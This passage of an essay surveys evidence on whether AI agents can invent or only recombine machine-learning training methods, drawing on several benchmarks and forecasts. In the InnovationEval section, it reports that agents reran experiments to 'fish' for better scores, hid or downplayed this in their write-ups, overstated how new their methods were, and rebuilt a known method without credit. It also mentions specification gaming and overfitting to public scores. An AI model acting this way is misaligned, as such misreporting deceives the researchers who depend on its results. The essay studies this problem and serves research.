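Chi and colleagues then had a language model classify what the submissions changed. Of the 263 it could classify, 141 altered only how the run was carried out, for example its length, its step size or which saved copy of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, through the loss, the update rule, the training data or the kind of feedback. These averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the rest. The stronger systems made such changes more often, so part of the gap reflects the strength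 of the systems rather than the kind of change. Letting a system reason for longer also made these changes more common, raising their share of submissions from 8 per cent at the lowest setting to 64 per cent at the highest.

The most successful changes were sensible and not very new. One project used GRPO to train a model to solve puzzles by trial and error, and the model solved 17 per cent of them. Some agents instead generated many puzzles, used an ordinary program to label every step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. The model then solved all the puzzles. This is good engineering, but it requires a program that already solves the problem. In another project, which averages the weights of 72 image models, an agent cut the time its test took from 190 seconds to 0.38, then used the test to compare five ways of choosing the average. One of the two best was greedy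 soup, a method that people published in 2022.

Two other large tests had similar results. In *MLS-Bench*, a set of 140 tasks, agents were better at tuning than at inventing methods and were far from reliably beating human designs. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, compared seven models on 36 long tasks and found that the best solutions mostly adapted or combined established techniques.

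There are signs that newer models go further. In a contest to train a small image network on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule. Anthropic's Fable also contributed new ideas, according to the forum post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. (Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.)

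### Measuring the distance from human designs

Two readers might disagree about a judgment such as "mostly combined known techniques." Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, used a count instead. They collected the published human methods for six tasks, such as recognizing bird species or forecasting the weather, for a total of 327 entries. Language models and human experts then divided the methods into modules and listed the choices people had made for each module.

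The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. Suppose a task has four modules: picture preparation, network, training loss and final prediction. Human method A uses cropped pictures, a transformer, the standard loss and a single network's prediction. Human method B uses whole pictures, a convolutional network, a special loss and an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. If an agent combines A's first three choices with B's ensemble, its method is at distance 1 from A and 3 from B. Its distance from human work is the smaller number, 1.

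Six agents attempted each task with and without a folder of human papers and code, for a total of 72 configurations. The agent matched or beat the best human result in ten of them, and eight of those ten were on the same task, labelling the emotions in short comments.

Of the methods the agents submitted, 45.3 per cent were at distance 0 from a human one and another 28.4 per cent were at distance 1. Only 3.2 per cent didn't fit the human modules at all, and none of these ranked in the top quarter for its task. The measure ignores settings and details of the code, so a method at distance 0 isn't necessarily a copy of a human program. An agent can use a human design exactly and still beat the human score by tuning it better.

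The agents seem to have worked mostly from memory. Five of the six could search the web, but they looked for existing methods in only 2 of their 60 configurations. The folder of papers improved the result in 20 of 36 comparisons and worsened it in 15.

Departing further from human designs didn't by itself improve an agent's results. MLEvolve departed from them much more often than the other agents, with more than half of its methods differing from the nearest human one in at least three modules, but it had the worst average rank. Unusual combinations can still win. On the weather task, the method with the lowest error also differed from the nearest human one in three modules, and its error was about 5 per cent below the human record.

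Each agent had 24 hours on a single V100, a 2017 NVIDIA chip, and at most ten submissions. These limits favour safe choices and make some modern methods impossible to train. Newer models have also replaced all the ones tested, including Opus 4.8, the best known. The larger problem is that Yang and colleagues built the modules from the human methods, so every human method was bound to fit. Judging whether 3.2 per cent is low would require building the modules from papers up to, say, 2023 and counting how many later human papers didn't fit. Many probably would fit, because most human research also recombines existing ideas.

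### InnovationEval

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared agents with SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), a human-invented reinforcement learning method for training language models, published in January 2026. In SDPO, a model tries a problem and receives feedback, such as an error message. The model is then trained to match, without the feedback, the predictions it makes with the feedback. GRPO, by contrast, scores only whole answers, so its scores don't show which step went wrong.

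Epoch asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new technique, starting from a strong existing method and improving on it. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the paper on SDPO, the technique used for comparison. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results as underwhelming. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over the starting method, but it also slowed training considerably. At similar training times, the part of Sol's method that counted achieved 15 per cent, equivalent to scoring 51.5 if the starting method scored 50 and SDPO 60. Even this gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol already had access to.

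Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best one. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of five will average about 1.2 points above the true level, even if the method does nothing. The agents' working notes show that they recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. A company using such agents would have to pay people to check every claim, which would offset part of the benefit.

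While Epoch was finishing its analysis, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several poor experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of them matched the original result.

This makes the main finding harder to interpret. An agent that can't reach SDPO's score even with the recipe apparently has trouble carrying out the idea, so a low score without the recipe doesn't show only a lack of ideas. The test also used a single paper, which was a published success. Other people surely spent as much computation on ideas for the same problem, found nothing, and didn't publish. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same starting code and 3,000 GPU-hours, and see how many found something as good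 as SDPO.

A test from late October is more favourable to agents. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) has 48 tasks from 13 areas of computer science. For each task, researchers deleted a paper's main contribution from its code and used the deleted part as the standard to meet. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58 per cent of its runs, and no other agent passed half. On 16 tasks, every agent failed. Each agent had one run per task, and the models may have been trained on some of the papers. Agents could also see from the missing code where an improvement was possible, which an inventor normally has to find out. Still, the results suggest that the best agents can now often reproduce research contributions, at least when they know where to look.

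### Research without a score

All of these tests gave the agent a number to improve or a standard to meet. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents open-ended research questions. They took the questions from two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8, and asked for a paper good enough for a leading conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for language-model calls, and additional money for GPUs. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing that study.

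The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Answering one of the questions was close to inventing a method, because the agent had to build a detector that warns when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was trained on. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, which didn't work, and concluded that looking inside the model offers no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

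The agents' first ideas were similar to those of the human researchers, but the agents tested them on small or artificial data and dropped them quickly. In the other project, on controlling a language model's persona, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human graders, but the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

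The agents did all the engineering themselves, though. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and checked their statistics. Most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected this. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant cheating. Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. A likely reason is that they had no score to raise, though the models and instructions also differed.

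Two papers is a tiny sample, and graders may be harsh when they know a machine wrote a paper and have answered the question differently themselves. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software ran into nearly all the same problems. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that their well-known position in the debate about self-improving AI could influence their work. They published most of the material so that others can judge it.

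### TasteVal

The most favourable result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a paper from a small company called P-Zero Research. To measure the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them separately from the skill of programming, the paper splits the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the result.

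The eight secret tasks include choosing training text for a language model and making a model resistant to hostile prompts. Across these tasks, 24 human experts took the Researcher's role under the same conditions, with the same Coder. They had 40 hours of computing on one GPU and could not use AI to plan experiments. The best human attempt at each task is the standard for comparison.

A model's compute multiplier is

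compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours, to reach the same score

If a model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2. If it uses all 40 hours and ends at a score that the expert had reached after 10, its multiplier is 0.25. Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's run. The frontier models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

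Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how quickly each model got there. The models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert's score is 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.8 has a multiplier of 0.25, and one that finishes at 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.5, so a final score only an eighth higher doubles the multiplier. The faster trend is good evidence that agents are getting cheaper to use for experiments, but much weaker evidence that they are finding better methods.

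TasteVal also includes a human comparison, which *When AI Designs AI* lacked. A language model with web access sorted 540 of the agents' final submissions into four classes. Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe, composed ones combine published parts, modified ones change the structure of at least one part, and invented ones contain a part that doesn't exist in the literature. None of the 540 was invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. With 40 GPU-hours, the human experts submitted nothing invented either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified.

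The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored gains smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check it.

### How both results can hold

TasteVal and InnovationEval have different starting points. Suppose a crude method scores 0 on some problem, the best combination of known techniques scores 1, and a new invention would score 1.2. TasteVal mostly measures how fast a researcher gets from 0 to around 1, where there are many known techniques to try and each may help. InnovationEval starts near 1 and tests whether a researcher can gain the last 0.2. An agent could become ten times faster at getting from 0 to 1 without making any progress on the last 0.2.

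How well agents do also depends on the quality of the feedback they get. TasteVal's tasks return scores quickly and with little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Reinforcement-learning runs like those in InnovationEval give slower, noisier feedback, so an agent that is poor at telling lucky results from real improvements can waste much of its budget.

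Opus 5.5 is also newer than Fable 5 and Sol and might do better on InnovationEval. But that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 fell short of SDPO even though they had probably read about it. Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7 on TasteVal.

The most useful next experiment would be a TasteVal task that starts from the best published method, with a human invention held back as the target. If the multiplier also kept doubling every few months on that task, it would be strong evidence that agents are becoming able to invent methods.

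So far, the public record doesn't show a large number of such inventions. The evaluation group METR, in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), plotted every source of data it could find up to August. Discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply, but discoveries of optimizations had not accelerated dramatically. METR notes that AI companies may be keeping discoveries to themselves. The unusually fast fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 makes this more plausible.

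### What recombination means for readability

As long as agents win by combining human ideas, people should be able to read the winning designs. Each part has a name and usually a paper that explains what it does and where it tends to fail, whereas nobody can look up the parts of VeLO or DiscoRL this way. In TasteVal, the Researcher also has to describe every experiment clearly enough for another agent to build it.

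Understanding how the changes work in combination is harder. In AI4AI-Bench, a typical submission made about three kinds of change at once, and nobody tested them separately. ASI-Arch's comparisons had the same weakness. Removing ten changes one at a time takes ten more training runs, and checking every pair, in case two changes only work together, takes another 45. That is practical for a five-minute run like Karpathy's but not for a large language model, so a company might well adopt the whole bundle because it works.

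People can't rely on the agents' own explanations of their methods. The write-ups in InnovationEval described in detail mechanisms that contributed little, and the comments in AlphaEvolve's matrix program were similarly misleading. Readers have to check the code and the experiments instead.

Combining can also add computation that a benchmark score doesn't reflect. In *When AI Designs AI*, the best method in each of the ten successful configurations was an ensemble. Averaging several networks' predictions is easy to understand, but running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one of the same size. People can therefore prefer a single network in practice even when an ensemble holds the benchmark record.

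Agents may not stay this close to human work. In TasteVal, modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol and became more common in stronger runs, and in AI4AI-Bench, longer reasoning led to deeper changes. If later agents begin to win with parts that have no human precedent, people will still be able to read the code. But there will be no papers explaining why those parts work, so people will have to run the experiments that a paper would normally have included.

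## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists the six cases and the best human design each had to beat. In the last column, "partly" means that people can follow a design but can't fully explain why it works.

| Case | What the search changed | Form of the result | Best human rival | Largest test | Won? | Adopted? | Readable? | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | layers and their connections | network code | transformer, Gated DeltaNet | 8 billion parameters | on images until 2020; small leads on language | pieces, such as squared ReLU | mostly | partly |
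| Lion | lines of an optimizer | six-line program | Muon | 7.5 billion parameters | no; about level with AdamW | rarely | yes | partly |
| Learned optimizers | weights of an optimizer network | weights | Muon | 8 billion parameters (VeLO, unstable); 1.3 billion (Celo2) | against AdamW; not against Muon at 1.3 billion | no | no | barely |
| DiscoRL | weights of the rule that sets an agent's targets | 754,778 weights | MuZero | full Atari benchmark, 3D worlds | yes on Atari; mixed elsewhere | no sign of it | no | barely |
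| AlphaEvolve | marked parts of any program | program | code by experts and compilers | Google's data centres, Gemini training | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Language-model agents | any part of the training code | edited code | SDPO, human experts | 3,000 GPU-hours | at tuning and combining; not at inventing | little public evidence | yes | partly |

AlphaEvolve is the only case with a plain yes under both "Won?" and "Adopted?", mostly for making existing computations faster. People can read its programs, but six cases are too few to show that this is why they succeeded. Its task was also easier than searching for optimizers, because engineers can time a new kernel in minutes.

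### People choose the form before the search starts

Whether people can read a result depends mostly on the search space. A search over programs returns a program, which is easier to read than the weights that meta-training returns. Researchers accept the weights because meta-training can adjust them all at once in small steps, which isn't possible with lines of code.

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these forms directly. They studied several parts of reinforcement-learning training, such as the optimizer, and produced most of them in three main ways. First, they trained a neural network to do the job. Second, they distilled that network into a formula by searching for an expression with nearly the same outputs. Third, they had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write code for the job, starting from a standard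 human-designed algorithm and revising it after each test.

The researchers subjectively rated the networks bad for interpretability, the formulas medium and the language model's code good. They rated the formulas below the code because distillation tended to fill the formulas with constants that obscured what they did, whereas the language model's proposals came with explanations in words.

Constants accumulate in evolved code too. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. On mathematical problems, the best program typically grew by a third in length over a run, while its number of constants grew by 70 per cent. On programming-contest problems, where the starting programs were already long, neither changed much. A reader can follow a line that multiplies something by 0.37 without being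 able to tell from it why 0.37 works better than 0.5.

### Do short rules transfer better?

Lion's designers suggested that short programs should carry over to new tasks better than neural networks, because a short program is less able to fit the quirks of the tasks used to develop it. If so, readable designs would have a lasting advantage. The next table compares the language model's code with the trained networks in Goldie and colleagues' tests.

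| Part of the training method | Inputs | Code on practice tasks | Code on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for changing the policy too much | 7 | worse | better |
| Simple optimizer | 8 | better | better |
| Optimizer with many inputs | 20 | much worse | much worse |
| Optimizer with many inputs and a memory | 20 | worse | better |

The code did better on new tasks in three of the four comparisons. But it started from human algorithms, and the winning program in the last row was nearly identical to Adam. The written optimizers also used a step size that the researchers had tuned for each environment, while the networks did not. The human starting point and the tuning could explain the better transfer just as well as the code's brevity could.

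Distillation is a cleaner test because the formula and the network do the same job. Goldie and colleagues concluded that turning a network into a formula is unlikely to improve its performance, contrary to what Lion's designers had suggested. Each result comes from a single meta-training run, so this isn't conclusive, but there is little evidence so far that a rule transfers better just because it is short.

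Simplicity did help Celo2, though. Older learned optimizers compute both a direction and a magnitude for each update. When Moudgil and colleagues removed the magnitude, the loss of a small language model fell from 3.90 to 3.81. The update rule was still a neural network, so simplifying a design doesn't necessarily make it readable.

### What favours readable designs

A better argument is that people can adopt a readable design in pieces. Developers adopted squared ReLU from Primer without most of its other changes, but nobody can extract the useful part of VeLO. A readable design can therefore more easily have some influence even when few people adopt the whole design.

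Engineers can also make readable rules run faster. Goldie and colleagues rated the trained networks slow to run and the written code fast. This difference matters most when the rule is large compared with the model it trains, as in their small reinforcement-learning tasks. Celo2 showed that it hardly matters when training a large language model, so speed is a weak reason to expect readable optimizers for frontier models.

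Debugging is a stronger reason to prefer designs people understand, since engineers can trace a fault in code to a particular line. Yet they don't always need to read a design to trust it. AlphaEvolve's change to Google's TPU circuit had to pass checks that the circuit still worked correctly, but nobody has a comparable check for an optimizer.

Language models also tend to write designs that resemble human ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, nearly all of the agents' methods fitted into modules from human work. Similarly, on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it in 20 per cent, according to Novikov and colleagues. The resemblance keeps the designs familiar, but it is no reason to expect them to outcompete human ones. Across Yang and colleagues' six tasks, the best human methods ranked better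 on average (2.67) than the best agent set-up (4.83).

### What could end the advantage

Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. VeLO, for example, did very well on 83 small tasks but failed on large models. Even so, easier testing could make understanding seem less necessary, because a company that can try an optimizer on a thousand tasks may not care how it works.

Richer search spaces are a bigger threat. In the row of the table where the code failed outright, the optimizer had 20 inputs, including the depth of each layer and whether a unit had stopped responding. The language model, o3-mini, couldn't combine them into a working rule, even with an explanation of each. Goldie and colleagues concluded that trained networks are practically the only option when a rule has many inputs. But o3-mini is far behind current models, and a newer one might well cope with 20.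 The limit on searching for formulas is harder to overcome. For a rule with 19 inputs and a memory, the researchers would have had to give the search the last 20 steps of each input, or 380 variables, which they considered too many to try.

Readable parts can also combine in unexpected ways. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports how much computation various human improvements to language models saved. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, almost three times the factor of 7.9 that the improvements saved together, even though people had designed and written papers about every one of them. A design with hundreds of machine-made changes would probably be even harder to predict from its parts.

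People might also leave code unread even when they could understand it. Pelleriti and colleagues' runs produced 10,672 different programs, far more than anyone would read. Nobody has to read them all, though, because typically only six edits separated the starting program from the winner on mathematical problems, and only four on contest problems. Much of the other activity was repetitive, with about 30 per cent of the added lines identical to lines the search had deleted earlier.

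The researchers also gave a language model the prompts that had led to 36 of the best programs, ten times each. It almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered 76 per cent of the original score. This suggests that a practical way to find the idea behind a result is to generate several versions and look for what the good ones have in common.

AlphaEvolve sped up an attention kernel by changing low-level GPU instructions, which engineers don't usually edit because compilers have already optimized them. Companies have long run enormous amounts of compiler output that nobody has read. But people wrote the compiler's rules and can inspect them when something goes wrong, a safeguard that a long history of unexplained edits doesn't offer.

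### How far cheap tests can take a search

Another problem in all six cases, for readable and opaque designs alike, is that the results of a search depend on how well its low-compute proxy tasks predict performance in a large run.

A simple model shows how much this matters. The figures in it are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the candidates' true gains at full size follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation *s*. Each candidate gets a score on the proxy task, and *r* is the correlation between that score and the true gain. If *r* is 1, the proxy ranks the candidates perfectly, and if *r* is 0, it is useless. When a search tries N candidates and keeps the one with the best proxy score,

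expected gain over the average candidate ≈ r × s × m(N)

where m(N) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of N random draws exceeds the average. It is 3.24 for a thousand candidates and 4.86 for a million.

| Candidates | r | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.97s |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 1.46s |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.94s |

With a thousand times as many candidates, the gain rises by only half. Doubling the correlation doubles it.

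The gain is relative to the average candidate, which may be much worse than the design people already have. Suppose the average candidate is 3 per cent worse than a well-tuned human design, and *s* is 2 per cent. With *r* at 0.3, the candidate with the best proxy score out of a thousand would be about 1 per cent worse than the human design, and the best out of a million would almost match it. With *r* at 0.6, the best out of a thousand would be 0.9 per cent better than the human design.

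Testing a few finalists at a larger scale greatly increases the expected gain. If *r* is 0.3 and the search tests the top ten of its thousand candidates at full size, then keeps the best, the expected gain rises from 0.97s to about 2.3s. Lion's funnel used the same idea. But ten full-size runs of a frontier model would be extremely expensive, so in practice the last test is usually run at a much smaller scale than real use.

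In the model, the candidates are independent, their scores and true gains both follow a bell curve, and the correlation is the same for good candidates as for ordinary ones. Real searches break all of these assumptions, which sometimes helps them. A language model trained on the research literature proposes better candidates on average. In the example, if the average candidate were 1 per cent worse than the human design instead of 3 per cent, a thousand candidates would be enough for a 0.9 per cent improvement with *r* still at 0.3. The language model's proposals will also resemble one another, but the effect is surprisingly small. If a thousand similar candidates are equivalent to only a hundred independent ones, m falls from 3.24 to 2.51.

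A good researcher also learns principles from low-compute experiments instead of just picking the best design. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) describes training agents to do this. In one test, the low-compute setting offered network widths of 256, 512 and 1,024, and the high-compute setting offered 320, 640 and 1,280, so the agent couldn't copy the best design. At first it chose the narrowest network in both settings, but during training it learned to prefer a medium width. The formula doesn't describe an agent like this, because the agent uses low-compute experiments to decide what to propose next at full size.

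Other departures from the model make things worse. A search that keeps raising a proxy score tends to find designs that exploit the proxy, so the correlation between the proxy and the real score falls among the top candidates. Pelleriti and colleagues found this on programming contests, where the systems could see a public score but hidden tests decided the real one. Two of the four systems overfitted to the public score on at least 30 per cent of the problems the researchers checked. On one problem, two systems raised their public scores, but on the hidden tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

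### How good are cheap tests?

Measured correlations are usually higher than 0.3, but they come from easier tests. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.54 between how architectures ranked after five minutes of training and how they ranked after longer training. The models had only about 8.6 million parameters, and the comparison varied training length but not model size. The same study suggests that *s* can be tiny. For a simple text notation for molecules, searching over architectures gave worse results than just tuning the default architecture, probably because the default was already nearly as good as possible.

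*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports a correlation below 0.75 between small and large models' rankings of training data with ordinary step sizes. Training the small models with very small step sizes raised the correlation. A better measure of success can also help. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) treats the choice of measure as a search for the one that correlates best with the large model's results.

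Careful tuning may matter most. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested whether models of 4 to 34 million parameters could be used to predict the loss of larger ones. The losses showed no visible pattern with 4 randomly chosen combinations of settings per size, but with 256 they followed a smooth curve that accurately predicted the loss of models up to 268 million parameters. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random settings came close to the best possible loss, against 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A new design can therefore look bad in a small test just because nobody found the right step size for it.

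This tuning uses up much of the compute that small models save. Lourie and colleagues calculate that a run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. At 256 runs per design, the same compute tests only 256 designs. In the simple model, testing fewer designs with tuning is better than testing more without it if tuning raises *r* by more than about half, for example from 0.3 to 0.46.

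Even well-tuned small experiments can leave it unclear which design will work better in much larger models. Lourie and colleagues tested whether a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range, should go before or after its main operations, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to answer. In their experiments, putting the layers before worked better as models grew to 134 million parameters. But when they extrapolated to much larger models, the result depended on an assumption about the lowest loss each design could reach. If both designs had the same limit, putting the layers before, now the usual choice, stayed ahead. If each had its own limit, the older design, with the layers after, eventually won. The researchers chose correctly by also considering which design was easier to tune, but they already knew the answer. An automated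 search that picked only by the lowest extrapolated loss could have chosen the wrong design.

Small experiments can sometimes predict results at much larger scales. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how one familiar recipe will improve is easier than ranking unfamiliar designs. Researchers also have to check small experiments against larger ones because, as the same paper points out, the small ones can't establish their own reliability.

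Agents don't necessarily think to check. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent first improved a 5.8-million-parameter network for pictures in ten classes, then moved to a 22-million-parameter network for a hundred classes. In the first phase it gained 0.68 percentage points by removing mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures. In the second it gained 0.77 points by putting mixup back. It had carried its old settings into the new phase without comment and retested them only after a person prompted it to. (The data changed along with the size, so size may not be the cause.)

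### Gains that appear only at scale

An improvement that saves the same share of computation at every scale is easy to find with small tests, but some of the most valuable improvements may save a larger share at larger scales. According to an influential earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models, even after adding estimates for improvements they hadn't tested. They think most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale.

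The larger one was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, the networks that many earlier language models used. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers extended these trends to the computation used by a typical notable model of 2023, and estimate that the switch to early transformers alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352.

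The other change was in how developers divide computation between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that models should grow much faster than their training data. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that the two should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. The two rules work almost equally well at the sizes the OpenAI team had tested, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 scale the newer rule reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7.

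Together, the two changes account for a factor of about 1,300 out of an estimated total of 3,360, or 88 per cent on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for gains that multiply. These figures are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the estimates extend the measured trends very far, and because better tuning of the LSTMs might narrow the gap.

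An automated search that used only small tests would still have picked the modern transformer, because an eightfold saving is hard to miss, but it would have badly underestimated the transformer's benefit. It would probably have missed Chinchilla scaling, as OpenAI's researchers did, partly because of choices about tuning and parameter counting that matter mostly in small models. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility of designs that do worse in small tests and better in large ones. For those designs, the correlation in the simple model would be negative, so trying more candidates would only make the search more certain to reject them.

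The amount of training data can also change the ranking. In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, Muon was the best optimizer at the usual ratio of training data to model size, but SOAP and a similar method, Kron, overtook it at eight times that ratio.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a different explanation of Gundlach and colleagues' finding. AI companies were rapidly increasing their computation, so researchers may have looked for algorithms that suited large computers. With a different goal, they might have found more improvements that work at every size, and automated researchers could now look for these. That is plausible, and such improvements would be much easier to test. But the ones Gundlach and colleagues measured were modest, even though people had worked on them for years. Apart from the switch to transformers, each saved less than a factor of two.

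### The price of insisting on readable designs

In several of the cases, a company that refused to use any training method its engineers couldn't read would have lost nothing. Google's readable scheduling rule performed better than the neural network Google considered as an alternative. ArchAgent's cache policies beat the human ones even when their length was limited. And when a version of Celo2 differed from Muon only in the learned part, the two performed equally well.

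A company might even be able to stop its searches earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their constants, using 24 tests for each. The tuned program was at least as good as the best program of the whole run in 13 of the 15 cases they compared. The later rewriting had therefore mostly created more code to read without improving performance beyond what tuning could achieve. Four of the five most helpful or most common kinds of edit would still have needed checking, but there would have been fewer such edits.

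The performance lost by making a rule readable seems to rise quickly with the number of inputs. For Goldie and colleagues' penalty, with 7 inputs, a formula worked about as well as the network it came from. For the simple optimizer, with 8 inputs, the formula worked less well, and one version produced invalid numbers on new tasks. With 20 inputs, both the formula and the language model's code failed badly, while the network worked. Insisting on readability there would have meant giving up the entire improvement and returning to a human-designed optimizer, at least with the tools of 2025.

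Requiring a readable rule could sacrifice the most performance in the case of DiscoRL, whose rule takes in hundreds of predictions and beat MuZero, the best-known readable alternative, on Atari. But that lead doesn't measure how much performance readability sacrifices, because people designed MuZero by hand and DiscoRL had the benefit of a large search. A fair comparison would give a current coding agent the same 103 environments and 123,000 core-hours that went into Disco103, require it to write a rule of limited length, and test both rules on games that neither search had used.

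## Forecasts and the evidence on pace

In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the AI training company MosaicML, publicly bet that a transformer-like model would still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. Sasha Rush, of Cornell University and the AI company Hugging Face, bet against him.

Frankle is very likely to win. Less than a month before the deadline, no model without attention seems to be near the top of the rankings, although the makers of the best closed models don't publish their architectures. Any dispute would most likely be about hybrids such as Qwen3-Next, which uses ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers. But hybrids still alternate between mixing information across positions and processing each position separately, so "transformer-like" seems a fair description.

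Rush could have won the bet with a rival designed by people, such as Mamba2, or by AI, such as one of ASI-Arch's networks. The bet is still a useful warning for anyone forecasting automated design, because many capable people with strong commercial reasons to replace the transformer have tried since 2017, and they have mostly ended up changing parts of it.

### When AI will do the research

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), made the forecast that bears most directly on training methods in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. AI had just produced a run of major results in mathematics, and Pachocki wrote that a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" was conceivable as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, takes this to mean that AI would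 contribute to the discoveries. Pachocki's word was "conceivably", so a 2027 without such advancements wouldn't prove him wrong.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further that month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

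Mathematics is an imperfect guide to pretraining, though. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI system can try many approaches and get immediate confirmation when one works. A search for pretraining methods has to rely on small, imperfect tests.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast on November 27, expects a longer wait. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster) would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. In earlier work, Erdil and Matthew Barnett discussed how a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold research back. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites that work among the reasons automation might speed up progress less than people expect.

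Chan and colleagues also collected forecasts from company heads. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was a few years away. Both run companies trying to build such a system, so they know more than outsiders but also have reasons to sound confident.

### Whether people will understand the results

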